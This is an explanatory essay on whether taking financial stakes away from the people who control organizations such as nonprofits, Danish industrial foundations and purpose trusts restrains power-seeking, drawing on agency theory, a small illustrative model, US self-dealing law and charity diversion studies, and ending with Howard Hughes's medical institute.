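# Does removing financial stakes restrain power-seeking in organizations that control valuable technology?

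## Ownership, control and the argument for taking money out

Most companies belong to people who both control them and keep the profits. In a sizeable minority of organizations, such as nonprofit hospitals, charitable trusts and the Danish foundations that control brewers and drug makers, the people in charge choose the directors and make the large decisions but have no right to the profits. Scholars of law and economics have studied such organizations for decades, mostly to find out whether they are efficient. Two AI developers have now made it pressing to know whether the people who run them also seek less power. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic has trustees who hold no shares, though its founders do.

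*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann 2006) defines ownership as two rights. The first is control, the right to choose the directors and approve the biggest decisions, such as a merger. Any person or body with that right is a controller. The second is the right to the net earnings, which economists call the residual claim because its holder gets what is left after workers, lenders and suppliers have been paid. The law usually gives both rights to the same people because someone who makes the decisions but cannot keep the gains has little incentive to produce any.

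Economists have long used the phrase "separation of ownership and control" to describe large listed companies, where managers run a business that thousands of small shareholders own. Fama and Jensen (1983) described it as a split between making decisions and bearing their risk, and saw the same split in mutuals and nonprofits. Hansmann, by contrast, counts the shareholders of a listed company as owners, however weak, because they can vote out the board and have a claim on the profits. In a nonprofit, nobody has both rights. This difference matters because an investor can buy up the shares of a badly run listed company and dismiss its managers, while a nonprofit has no shares to buy. "Control without ownership" here refers to the nonprofit case, in which the people who hold control have no claim on the profits.

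### The legal forms

The simplest way to remove financial stakes from control is to use a nonprofit corporation. A nonprofit may earn any amount, but the law forbids it to pay its surplus to the members, directors or officers who control it, a rule known as the non-distribution constraint. It must put the surplus back into its work, though it may still pay salaries. The United States has about 1.3 million nonprofits, broadly defined (Hwang and Lund, 2025, *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*). Many rely on donations, but others, including most nonprofit hospitals, rely on fees and look much like businesses from the outside.

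In a foundation-owned firm, a nonprofit foundation controls an ordinary business. The founder gives the foundation a controlling block of shares and cannot take it back. Thomsen (2012) explains in *What Do We Know (and Not Know) about Industrial Foundations?* that the foundation has no owners or members. A charter sets its purpose, a government office checks that it follows the charter, and its board often picks its own successors. The company can still list on a stock exchange, typically by selling shares with few votes to the public while the foundation keeps those with many. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled its brewery since 1882. American examples are scarce because a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from owning more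 than 20% of a company's voting shares. The trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company predates that law.

A mutual is a company that its customers own. On paper, the policyholders of a mutual life insurer have both the votes and the claim on earnings. The form suited life insurance because a customer pays premiums for decades before the insurer owes anything, and outside investors who owned the insurer could meanwhile gamble with the money or pay it out to themselves. In the United States, only mutuals managed to sell whole-life policies until states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the mid-nineteenth century. But policyholders are many and scattered, and few vote. Hansmann concludes that most American mutual life insurers have in effect been nonprofits from the start, with boards that choose their own successors and a growing pool of assets that the policyholders never fully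 receive.

Trusts can also achieve this result. Trustees hold property that they must use for someone or something other than themselves. A charitable trust serves a charitable cause, while a purpose trust serves some other stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. The clothing company Patagonia shows how completely control can be separated from profits. In 2022 its founder's family transferred all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust, and gave the other 98%, which carries no votes, to an environmental nonprofit. Chouinard (2022), in *Earth is now our only shareholder*, wrote that the family would guide the trust and elect its leaders. As Fortune (2022) pointed out, the family gave away the profits but kept control.

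A public authority is a body that a government sets up to run something like a port, a bridge or a power system, usually under an appointed board. It has no shareholders, and its board members may not take its surplus. Hansmann treats governments as a kind of consumer cooperative, with residents as the customer-owners, but he places municipalities on the borderline between a cooperative and a nonprofit. An authority with an appointed board is closer to a nonprofit than a municipality is, because residents can influence the board only through the politicians who appoint it.

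The public benefit corporation does not by itself belong on this list, because its shareholders keep the votes and the profits. It is a for-profit company whose directors, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over how directors strike that balance. A Delaware court first ruled on these duties in July 2026, after a financing that would let investors raise their holding in one such company from about 25% to nearly 85%. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court held that directors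 who sell control must balance all three interests and need not simply get the best price for shareholders. The court then dismissed the claims against the directors. The form therefore gives directors more room to consider the public, but in this case the votes and profits were going to a small group of investors.

### Whose money is at stake

Even when no individual can profit, an organization can gain or lose a great deal as a company's value changes. Novo Holdings manages the wealth of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, and holds 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk. If those shares doubled in price, the foundation would be much richer and could pay for more research, but a foundation director who owns no shares and draws a fixed fee would be no richer. The foundation has an institutional stake, which its directors may not take for themselves.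 A director would have a personal stake only if she had shares, options or some outside investment that rose with the company.

Danish foundations normally pay their directors a fixed fee. Hansmann and Thomsen found that directors get no stock options or other variable pay and rarely, if ever, own part of the company. Directors of foundations that control listed companies receive only about a third of what directors of listed companies do. The institution's assets can change sharply without affecting these fees. Novo Holdings' assets fell by 34% in 2025, BioSpace reported, but a director on a fixed fee would have lost no pay as a result.

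An institutional stake is still a financial stake, however. A board that funds research has a legitimate reason to want larger dividends, and therefore a larger company. It also decides where the money goes. The board is not always free to give up its stake. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles oblige it to keep a controlling interest in Novo Nordisk, even if a cautious investor might advise selling.

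### Why trust a seller who cannot keep the profit?

Hansmann's 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* gives the leading explanation of why nonprofit businesses exist. Markets work well when buyers can compare offers, agree on clear terms and check afterwards that the seller kept to them. For some services, buyers cannot check. In nursing homes, his standard example, residents may be too frail to judge their care or complain about it, and an insurer often pays the bill. An owner could save money by sedating patients to keep them quiet, and quite possibly nobody would notice. Donors to a famine charity face the same problem because they never see whether the food arrived.

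Hansmann called this contract failure. A nonprofit nursing home has the same opportunity to cheat, but the people who control it are not allowed to keep the savings, so they have less reason to do it. Buyers who cannot inspect the service can at least check the seller's legal form. Hansmann accepted that managers with no profit motive may run an organization less efficiently, but argued that in some markets the extra trust is worth the waste.

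Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that contract-failure theory fits donors but confuses matters when applied to paying customers. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) goes much further, arguing that nonprofit and for-profit managers will both cheat. Bad care costs less to provide, but it also takes less effort, so a manager who cannot keep the savings still gains leisure. This follows if managers want only income and leisure. Hansmann's reply, in effect, is that once the prospect of profit is gone, managers are also guided by pride, professional standards and identification with the organization's goals. Deduction alone cannot settle which account of managers' motives is more accurate.

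Hwang and Lund raise a different problem, which is that nonprofits also control companies whose products anyone can judge, such as the car-parts maker Mahle, which is 99.9% foundation-owned, and the furniture chain IKEA. Customers of these companies hardly need the reassurance of nonprofit control. Thomsen's account of foundations suggests that the founder does. A founder who wants to leave her shares to support the company's future has to worry that managers or other shareholders will take the gift for themselves, and a foundation without owners protects against that.

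In all these versions, the danger is that somebody will take money or skimp on the work. Hansmann's theory was not meant to show that a controller can also be trusted with power.

### The argument in five premises

The case for taking money out can be put as follows.

1. Controllers misuse organizations mainly for money. The typical abuse is self-dealing, which means using control to move an organization's money or opportunities to oneself or one's associates.
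2. Law can remove the personal stake in fact. A ban on dividends is not enough if the same money can leave as salary, as a contract for a friend's firm or through an outside investment.
3. Controllers without a stake still do the work and follow the mission. Something other than profit has to motivate them, and it has to pull toward the stated purpose.
4. The arrangement lasts once the asset becomes very valuable. Nobody carries out a conversion, which turns a nonprofit or mutual into a company with private shareholders. Nor does the organization slip into mission drift, a lasting move away from its purpose that no one openly decided on.
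5. Someone can correct the controllers when they fail.

Conclusion: removing financial stakes restrains power-seeking, that is, gaining or keeping more ability to decide for others than the organization's purpose requires.

These are all plausible, but the first needs the most scrutiny because the premise is about misuse for money and the conclusion is about power. If people seek power mainly to get rich, removing the chance to get rich removes their main reason to seek it. If they also like power for its own sake, or believe that nobody else should have it, they still have a motive. Economists call one version of this empire-building, in which managers pursue growth for the standing and reach it brings them. The non-distribution constraint may even encourage it, because a surplus that cannot go to owners generally goes back into the organization. Hansmann notes that a nonprofit can keep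 growing on any positive return, however small.

The premises also depend on one another. Hansmann observes that managers who cannot profit from selling a nonprofit's business may lose salary and status if they do sell, which gives them a reason not to. This supports the fourth premise only while the second holds, because once a sale can make the managers rich, the same self-interest favors selling. The plan itself makes the fifth premise harder to satisfy. Shareholders monitor managers because their own money is at stake, so an organization that removes shareholders loses both a temptation and a source of oversight. In the United States, that oversight falls to state attorneys general, who, as Hwang and Lund note, generally lack the resources and the incentive to do it carefully.

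### Why valuable technology is a hard case

Money is most of what someone can gain from controlling a brewery. Without a claim on the profits, the controller gets a fee, some prestige and a say in decisions about the beer. Someone who controls technology that other people depend on, such as a medicine, a communications network or a powerful computer system, can also decide who gets it, on what terms, and which rivals or governments have to ask for access. These powers come with the votes. Patagonia's owners were able to give away 98% of the stock and still make all the decisions. The same split at a company with an indispensable product would leave its controllers with a great deal of influence, even though they received no profits.

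High value also makes the other premises less likely to hold. It raises the reward for finding a way around the ban on private gain, and it provides money for lawyers and lobbyists who can wear down a regulator. Power-seeking can also be hard to distinguish from doing the job. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation removed Novo Nordisk's chief executive and overhauled its board, BioSpace reported, after the company had lost its lead in obesity drugs to Eli Lilly. A charity was exercising great power over one of Europe's biggest drug makers, but it was also doing roughly what one would want from a responsible controller of a company in trouble, and its articles require it to stay in control. To call this power-seeking, one would have to show that the foundation took more control than its purpose required, and its directors' lack of shares does not settle that question.

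## What a controller's incentives become when the stake is zero

People who set up nonprofits worry that whoever controls an organization will profit too much from it, but economists who study companies have mostly worried that a manager will own too little of the business to care what happens to it. Their field, agency theory, studies people who make decisions on behalf of others. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) explains that people in an organization want different things and that the conflicts between them are costly, more so in some forms of organization than in others. If that is right, removing a controller's stake will change her conflicts of interest rather than eliminate them.

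### What a dollar of perks costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, imagined an entrepreneur who owns all of a business and runs it. He spends some of its money on things he enjoys, such as thick carpets, a bigger computer than the work needs, or supplies from a friend's firm. All of this comes out of his own wealth, so he stops when another dollar of carpet is worth no more to him than a dollar. Then he sells 5% of the shares. A dollar of carpet now costs him 95 cents, so he buys a little more. If he keeps a fraction *s* of the shares, a dollar of perks costs him *s* dollars and the other shareholders pay the rest, so perks cost him nothing when *s* is zero.

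"Theory of the Firm" uses perks as its running example, but it argues that lack of effort is probably the worse problem, because a manager with a small stake has little reason to take on the trouble and anxiety of a promising new venture. It also notes that the same conflicts arise in universities, mutual companies and government authorities, but leaves those cases to others.

"Theory of the Firm" (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) shows that an entrepreneur who sells shares in his company bears the whole loss from the extra perks he will then take. Buyers expect him to spend more on perks once he owns less, so they offer a lower price. If he keeps a fraction a of the company, and it will be worth V′ after the extra perks, they pay (1 − a)V′ for their part. He still holds aV′, which leaves him with V′ in total. He therefore has a good reason to accept auditors and spending limits, which raise the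 price he can get. A founder who gives her shares to a foundation doesn't have this reason, because there is no buyer to offer her less for what her successors will waste.

Jensen and Meckling also observed in a footnote that the right to hire and fire the manager has a value of its own, apart from the right to the profits, and they left the subject to a future paper. That was reasonable in a theory of how companies raise money, but as a result the founding paper of the field contains little about the value of power.

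### Three temptations in one small model

A simple model can show how the same stake pushes a controller in different directions. The model draws on agency theory, but none of the papers discussed here contains it in this form, and its numbers are made up for illustration. Let a be the controller's share of the profits, which is 1 for a sole owner and 0 for the director of a nonprofit. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

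Suppose a controller owns a share a of a company and diverts an amount d to herself from its initial value, V. She gains d but loses ad, her share of the missing money. Hiding the diversion and risking punishment cost her (k/2)d², where k measures how strict enforcement is. Because d is squared, each further dollar adds more to this cost than the last. Her payoff is a(V − d) + d − (k/2)d². She keeps taking until the net gain from one more dollar, 1 − a, equals the added cost, kd, so she takes d = (1 − a)/k.

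*Profit at the mission's expense.* Here x is the extra profit the company makes by acting against its mission, as in Hansmann's nursing-home example. The money goes to the company, so the controller receives only her share, ax. The cost to her, (m/2)x², represents her conscience and the complaints, and m measures how steeply this cost rises with x. Her payoff is ax − (m/2)x², which she maximizes by choosing x = a/m.

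In a model of empire-building, the controller chooses p, the amount by which the organization expands beyond what its purpose needs. Each unit of expansion gives her standing and reach that she values at g. It also costs the company h in lost profit, of which she bears a fraction *a*. The constant c measures how quickly the effort and the resistance grow as she expands. Her payoff is gp − ahp − (c/2)p², so she chooses p = (g − ah)/c.

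The table uses m = 0.05, g = h = 1 and c = 0.1.

| Controller's share (a) | Enforcement (k) | Diversion (d) | Profit at the mission's expense (x) | Empire-building (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

When the controller goes from owning half the company to owning none of it, she stops squeezing patients for profit, as Hansmann's theory of nonprofits predicts. She also diverts twice as much to herself and builds twice as large an empire, because she no longer bears any of the resulting losses. If enforcement then becomes five times as strict, the amount she diverts falls to 2, less than she took as a half-owner. Empire-building stays at 10 because the model assumes that enforcement (k) does not affect it. That assumption is fairly realistic, since an auditor can trace a payment to a director's brother-in-law,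 whereas a new hospital wing is lawful, appears openly in the accounts, and may even be needed.

The sizes in the table depend on the constants chosen, but the directions for diversion and mission hold for any positive constants. For any such constants, k must also rise by a factor of 1/(1 − a) to keep diversion unchanged when a controller loses a stake of a. This means k must double for a half-owner and increase tenfold for a founder who gives up her 90% stake. The non-distribution constraint itself raises k, but only if someone enforces it. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* traces the failure of nonprofit oversight partly to strict limits on who may sue.

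Removing the controller's financial stake restrains empire-building only if expansion makes money, in which case h is negative. With h = −1, the half-owner chooses p = 15 because she likes the reach and also gets half of the extra profit, while the controller with no stake still chooses 10. Expansion may well be profitable for a company whose technology everyone wants. A controller with no stake expands to g/c whether expansion makes or loses money. The only ways to reduce that figure are to find someone who cares less about reach or to put more obstacles in the controller's way.

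### As the stake shrinks toward zero

Business families in many countries control companies in which they own very little. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, studied how they do it and how it affects their decisions. One way is to sell nonvoting shares to the public. Another is a pyramid, in which a family owns half of a company that owns half of a second company that owns half of a third. The family then has complete control of the third company with a claim on 12.5% of its profits. In one of the paper's Swedish examples, the Wallenberg family's holding company had about 95% of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux and less than 7% of the equity.

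Suppose such a controller has to choose between two projects, and the less valuable one offers her a larger private benefit, such as business for another firm she owns. She picks the worse project whenever the value lost is less than (1 − a)/a times her extra benefit, where a is her share of the equity. If that extra benefit is worth 3% of the worse project's value, a controller with half the equity rejects the better project only when it is worth less than 3% more, while one with a tenth rejects it even when it is worth up to 27% more. The same applies to selling a business. If keeping it gives her a private benefit worth 5% of its value, a controller with half the equity will sell at 5% above its value, but one with a tenth wants 45%. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expected such companies to expand, hoard cash and hold back dividends.

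At a stake of 1% the multiplier is 99, and it grows without limit as the stake approaches zero. In the small model above, diversion only doubles when a half-owner loses her stake. The results differ because the simple version of their argument puts no other limit on what the controller takes. They name two such limits, law and reputation. Reputation matters to a family that will want to sell more shares one day, and they cite evidence that South African families with better reputations tended to hold smaller stakes. A foundation that never needs outside investors would not face that pressure.

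Nonprofit directors also differ from shareholders with a stake of zero. Much of what Bebchuk and colleagues meant by private benefits was self-dealing, and the law bars nonprofit directors from enriching themselves that way. The formula applies best to benefits the law doesn't prohibit, like being in charge of something large.

*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, a later paper by Bebchuk and Kastiel, examines ways for officials or large investors to make controllers keep a minimum fraction of the equity. The founder of a nonprofit does roughly the opposite by removing the controller's stake. Both remedies make sense because they address different risks. Bebchuk and Kastiel want to protect investors from a controller who wastes their money, and a bigger stake means she bears more of the loss. The nonprofit founder wants to protect patients or donors from a controller who profits by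 cheating them, and a bigger stake would give her more to gain from doing so.

Fama and Jensen considered nonprofits, where the stake is zero. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could take its donations, but the people who work there still can, and no takeover threatens them. They argued that this explains who sits on nonprofit boards. A listed company can fill its board with its own managers and outside experts because a takeover remains possible if they fail. Nonprofit boards have few voting insiders, and most of their members are substantial donors who serve without pay and are unlikely to take money from an organization to which they keep giving their own.

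The Roman Catholic Church was an odd case for them because it is funded by donations but has no board of donors with real power. They argued that the terms of the priesthood partly substitute for such a board. A priest has no wife or children to enrich. His training is of little use to any other employer, and the Church guarantees him a living for life, so his interests are tied to its survival. They predicted that if priests could marry, the Church would need lay councils to control its money.

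These arrangements all guard against diversion by choosing people who have little interest in the organization's money. They do much less to prevent empire-building. A wealthy donor on a museum's board may not want any of its money but still want it to be the biggest museum in the country.

### Why a selfish founder would choose a nonprofit

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, showed that even a completely selfish founder might give up her financial stake. In their model, she chooses the legal form, sells a service at an agreed price, and then decides its quality, which no court can judge. Skimping saves money but also hurts her, for example by damaging her reputation or troubling her conscience. The owner of a for-profit company can keep the savings as cash. The founder of a nonprofit can spend them only on perks, such as a nicer office or a shorter working day,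 which are worth less to her than cash, so she gains less by skimping.

Suppose good service costs $2 to provide and poor service costs 50 cents, but the shame of providing poor service is as bad for the founder as losing $1. Suppose also that she values perks at half as much as cash. A for-profit founder skimps, because the $1.50 she saves outweighs the shame. A nonprofit founder would save the same $1.50 but get only 75 cents' worth of perks from it, so she provides good service. Customers can work this out, just as Jensen and Meckling's share buyers could. If they will pay $10 for good service and $4 for poor service, the for-profit founder ends up with $2.50 after costs and shame. The nonprofit founder has a surplus of $8, worth $4 to her in perks, so she is better off for having given up the right to the profits.

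Suppose instead that customers will pay $10 more for either version. The for-profit founder ends up with $12.50 and the nonprofit founder with only $9, so a selfish founder would now choose the for-profit. Glaeser and Shleifer proved more generally that nonprofit status is attractive where customers care a lot about quality they cannot enforce, and becomes less attractive as profits rise. They concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. In their model, then, a selfish founder whose nonprofit turns out to control something enormously valuable would wish she had chosen a for-profit. Her promise also binds her only if she cannot convert the nonprofit into a business after collecting the money. Glaeser and Shleifer judged American law to be fairly reliable at preventing this, though they admitted some abuses.

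Organizations can win trust by means other than giving up profits. Glaeser and Shleifer mention universities and luxury carmakers that rely on their reputations, and diamond sellers who rely on certificates from an outside institute (itself a nonprofit). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* (2014) argues more broadly that strong enough market punishment should, at least in theory, secure good quality whatever the legal form.

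The theory also predicts that nonprofits will offer more workplace perks than their for-profit rivals. As Warren explains in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives*, someone who cannot take profits home must find another use for them, and the other uses are worth less to her. In their analysis of donations, Glaeser and Shleifer also assume that perks lose their appeal as they accumulate, so a richer nonprofit has even less reason to skimp and its quality rises. This assumption is plausible for offices and holidays but much less clear for influence. If a controller can spend the surplus on making the organization larger, and she doesn't tire of growth as she does of perks, a rich nonprofit may treat its customers honestly and generously while still pushing hard to grow.

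### Are motives fixed?

The obvious weakness of this analysis is that the controller's wants never change. In the small model, a falls to zero while her conscience and her taste for reach stay the same. Hansmann and Thomsen contrast this approach with the identity economics of George Akerlof, Rachel Kranton and others, which holds that a job can change what a person wants. Hansmann and Thomsen were struck by how often directors of Danish foundations describe their role as the one the founder set out in the charter. Such directors may come to see themselves as the founder's heirs and look after the company as if it were theirs.

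If that happens, giving up the stake and taking on the role will change several parts of the model at once. A director who thinks of the company's money as a trust from its founder will feel worse about taking it, which has the same effect as a higher k. If the role also halves her appetite for reach, so that g falls from 1 to 0.5, she builds an empire of 5, no larger than the half-owner's. But the role might equally well increase that appetite, since a founder can want his company to last forever without wanting his successors to be modest.

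Some evidence goes against the model with fixed motives. Agency theory predicts that foundation-owned firms will make wasteful takeovers, but *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) found that investors reacted better to takeovers by listed foundation-owned firms than to those by comparable companies. However, founders choose which companies to put in a foundation, so these firms may have been unusual to begin with. A profitable takeover can also extend the controller's reach.

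Hansmann and Thomsen compared Danish foundations with one another to learn more about their directors' motives. They scored each foundation on features such as how separate its board was from the company's board and whether it had its own office. Companies under high-scoring foundations earned more. One explanation is that separation stops the company's managers from winning over the foundation's board, which requires no change in anyone's motives. The other is that separation makes directors feel like owners. Hansmann and Thomsen think only the second can explain why these companies do so well, but they concede that their data cannot clearly distinguish between the two.

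They find some support in the record of Denmark's foundation-owned banks. A 1988 law let savings associations become listed companies controlled by a foundation. These foundations had no celebrated founder for directors to identify with, and 6 of the 17 associations that converted survived to 2009. But the law also required most of a foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board, so the lack of distance between foundation and bank explains the failures about as well as the lack of a founder does. The Danish parliament dropped that requirement in 2011, which allowed foundations without a celebrated founder to be more distant from their banks. If the banks then did better, that would favor the explanation in which motives stay fixed, though with so few banks the result could easily be luck.

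A better test would follow the same directors as their stakes change while the board's rules and the quality of its information stay the same. If motives are fixed, perks and unprofitable growth should change soon after the stake does. If roles shape motives, behavior should depend more on how long a director has served and how seriously the board takes its charter, even when nobody's stake changes. Researchers would also have to measure something other than profit, which most of these studies use, because a controller can run a company very profitably and still hold far more power than the company's purpose requires.

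## Self-dealing: how controllers take money without owning shares

The model above represents the law with one number, k. Real law is much stricter about some ways of taking money than about others, so a controller who wants money can look for the easiest way.

If the director of a nonprofit laboratory moves $2 million of its money to her own account without permission, she commits theft. If she has the laboratory rent a building she owns, she is self-dealing, because she decides for the tenant and collects as the landlord. If an independent board pays her $2 million because similar laboratories pay that much, her pay is high but lawful. If she spends the money on a marble lobby, she wastes it but doesn't take it for herself. These cases are harder to tell apart when she controls the people who are supposed to judge her. Friends on the board can approve an inflated salary, and then only someone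 outside the laboratory is likely to object.

### How the money leaves

Salary is the simplest way for controllers to take money because a nonprofit has to pay its staff. American law requires only that total pay, including perks, be reasonable, and what is reasonable depends largely on what other employers offer. In an industry where executives earn tens of millions of dollars, a nonprofit can defend paying tens of millions too.

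US law did little to block the other channels until 1969. At Congress's request, the Treasury Department (1965) investigated private foundations, which are charities typically funded by one donor or family. Most behaved well, but a minority did not, and some donors plainly still thought of the money as theirs. One foundation made its donor 29 loans in five years, totaling about $145,000. He repaid them before the foundation closed its books each year and borrowed some of the money again a few days later, so the loans never appeared on its balance sheet.

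Property deals could be worth far more. Another foundation received stock worth about $500,000, but the donor's children had an option to buy it for about $700,000 at any time in the next ten years. Six years later the stock was worth $5.5 million, and the children bought it at the option price. If the price had collapsed, the foundation would have borne the loss.

Jobs for relatives and friends are harder to trace. One foundation controlled a manufacturer with about 800 employees, and Treasury officials saw no practical way to make sure none of them got special treatment because they knew a donor.

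An outside investment can enrich a controller even if the organization never pays her anything. Suppose a director owns 5% of a supplier, and a contract with her nonprofit raises the supplier's value by $40 million. She gains $2 million, even if the nonprofit paid a fair price. A technology company could also raise a partner's value by choosing one technical design over another. Sam Altman's outside investments have raised this concern at OpenAI, where he is chief executive. Insiders can also gain if they receive shares when a nonprofit converts into a company.

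### From fair prices to a flat ban

Congress first tried to stop self-dealing by foundations in 1950. The House voted to forbid most financial deals between a foundation and its insiders. The Senate preferred to allow any deal made at arm's length, on terms strangers might agree to, and its version became law. A loan to a donor, for example, needed "adequate" security and a "reasonable" rate of interest.

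These words proved very hard to enforce. One foundation lent money to its donor's company in return for a spoken promise to mortgage some land if the foundation asked. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) objected that the promise would be worthless if the company failed, but a federal court in Texas accepted it as adequate security. Another foundation bought 20,000 shares from its donor at $20 when the market price was $18. Four brokerage houses vouched for the price because the block was so large, and the government could not prove a violation. The Treasury Department observed that the same person might be on both sides of a supposedly arm's-length deal.

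Treasury officials therefore recommended going back to the flat ban, and Congress largely did so in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. The law forbids a foundation to buy from, sell to, rent from or lend to its insiders, even on fair terms. The main exception is reasonable pay for services the foundation needs. Insiders include the foundation's large donors, its managers, their close relatives, and companies in which these people together hold more than 35% of the votes.

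An insider who breaks the ban has to undo the deal and pay a tax on the amount involved for each year the deal stood. The 1969 law set the rate at 5%, and Congress doubled it in 2006. If she refuses to undo the deal, she owes a further 200% of the amount. She pays these taxes herself, which makes more sense than the older penalty of canceling the foundation's tax exemption.

Public charities, which draw support from a wider public and include most nonprofit hospitals, face a looser rule. The federal tax code had no comparable penalty for them until 1996, and enforcement fell mostly to the states (Kurtz 2004). The 1996 law allows deals with insiders but taxes the "excess benefit", the amount by which the charity overpaid. If a charity pays its president $500,000 for work worth $300,000, she must return the extra $200,000 and pay a 25% tax on it, or $50,000. If she doesn't return the money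 in time, she owes another $400,000.

Somebody still has to decide what her work is worth. If disinterested directors approve her pay in advance, compare it with pay elsewhere, which may include for-profit companies, and write down their reasons, the law presumes the pay is reasonable unless the IRS shows otherwise. So at public charities the law relies on the same kind of judgment that Treasury officials had found unworkable at foundations. This makes some sense because a public charity usually has more people watching it, but controllers can still take a lot of money as salary wherever private employers pay very well.

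Both laws also do little about outside investments. A director with 5% of a supplier is far below the 35% threshold, and if the charity pays the supplier a fair price, there is no excess to tax. State law requires directors to be loyal to the charity, and many boards ask them to disclose such interests and stay out of the vote, but the director still keeps the gain.

The 1969 act also limited how much of a business a foundation may own. The Treasury survey behind this rule covered about 1,300 foundations. According to HistPhil (2020), these included every foundation with at least $10 million in assets. About 180 of the surveyed foundations held at least 10% of a class of a company's stock, and 40 owned a company outright. In 121 cases, the donor or his associates also held shares in the same company.

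Treasury officials worried that foundations would compete unfairly with taxpaying firms, keep profits in the business that could have gone to charity, and let commerce crowd out their charitable work. They also thought that owning a business gave a foundation more chances for self-dealing than any list of prohibitions could cover. They proposed limiting a foundation's stake in a business to 20%. Congress adopted the limit and tightened it by counting insiders' own shares toward the total.

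Power was a secondary concern for the Treasury. Critics had called foundations dangerous concentrations of economic and social power, and the Treasury answered that foundations were, for the time being, handling the problem well enough themselves. Yet its first example of a foundation in business controlled 26 companies, mostly in one city, including a big newspaper, the state's largest radio station and several banks. Officials described these holdings as an "economic empire of substantial power and influence". The ban on self-dealing would not have affected these holdings, but the 20% limit does, because it restricts control whether or not anyone is profiting.

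The ban has not ended self-dealing. In 2003 the Boston Globe investigated charitable foundations, and Nonprofit Quarterly's *Almost Crimes* (2007) revisited four of the cases, which involved self-dealing, overlapping boards and extravagant spending.

### Few cases in Denmark

Denmark lets foundations control large companies indefinitely and relies heavily on disclosure to keep their directors honest. Each foundation must send the Danish Business Authority audited reports that list every transaction in which an insider has a conflict of interest. A rule like this would have exposed the American donor's 29 loans, because it covers transactions made during the year, not just what remained at the end.

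Hansmann and Thomsen report that very few cases of self-dealing have become public in Denmark, though they admit that data are scarce. A low count can mean either little self-dealing or little detection. If 2% of 110 foundations had a case of self-dealing each year and one case in ten became public, the public would hear of a new case about once every four and a half years. The rate would be the same if only 0.2% of the foundations had a case each year and every case became public.

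Foundation-owned companies earn about as much on average as similar companies. If their directors were draining large sums, they ought to earn less. This is decent evidence against wholesale looting, but not against smaller self-dealing, such as a director steering a modest contract to a friend, because the cost would be too small to notice in the accounts of a company the size of Novo Nordisk. Smaller foundation-owned companies do tend to earn less than their peers, but poor management could explain that as well as self-dealing could.

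Outside oversight is also weak. The Danish regulator may not intervene in business decisions and can replace directors only for gross violations. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of just one recent case, involving a foundation set up to evade creditors. Private parties generally cannot sue. On rare occasions the regulator has cut directors' fees that it considered excessive. But if a director's outside shares rise in value without any transaction, a list of conflicted transactions won't show the gain.

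### What American charities report

American charities provide better numbers, though mostly about theft. Since 2008 they have had to disclose any significant "asset diversion" (unauthorized use of their assets) on a public tax form. A diversion is significant if it exceeds $250,000, 5% of the charity's receipts, or 5% of its assets.

Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, collected 764 such reports from 2008 to 2012. They matched the charity in each report with one of similar size, in the same field and year, that had reported no diversion, and compared the two groups on eleven features of governance. The last column of the table gives the results from a single statistical model that includes all eleven features and controls such as age and growth.

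| Feature | Charities with a diversion | Matched charities | Fewer diversions in the full model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | 52% | 67% | Yes |
| Board receives the tax form before filing | 73% | 80% | Yes |
| Audit committee | 51% | 64% | Not clearly |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | 66% | 76% | Yes |
| No family or business ties among leaders | 77% | 81% | Not clearly |
| Average share of independent directors | 81% | 84% | Not clearly |
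| Whistleblower policy | 45% | 53% | Not clearly |
| Management kept in-house | 86% | 92% | Yes |
| Municipal bond debt | 6% | 10% | Yes |
| Government grants | 46% | 33% | Yes |
| Donations restricted to a stated use | 40% | 51% | Yes |

Harris and colleagues report the reduction as 38% for bond debt and for government grants, and about 35% for audits and for in-house management. They seem to have read logistic regression coefficients directly as percentages. Converting the coefficients to odds gives reductions closer to 30%, which is still large.

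The result for government grants is less reliable. Charities with diversions were more likely to have such grants. Grants are associated with a lower likelihood of diversion only when the model controls for complexity, which it measures by counting a charity's types of income, including government grants. A charity that adds a grant to its existing income therefore changes both variables, and according to the model's coefficients, a diversion then becomes more likely.

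Harris and colleagues claim only an association, not a cause, and note that well-run charities probably catch and report more of their diversions, which would make good governance look less effective than it is. A bigger problem for the second premise is that the insiders identified in half the reports could be bookkeepers or volunteers as easily as directors. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Six Problems* distinguishes charities that abuse the public's trust from charities whose own staff abuse the charity's trust. A controller with the authority to approve a contract with her own firm may never be counted as having diverted anything. About four-fifths of the charities also had annual budgets under $5 million, so the study is weak evidence about organizations with billions at stake.

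### Howard Hughes and his medical institute

In 1953 the industrialist Howard Hughes gave all the stock of Hughes Aircraft, a leading maker of defense electronics, to a new medical charity. He made himself the charity's only trustee, so he still controlled the company after giving up ownership.

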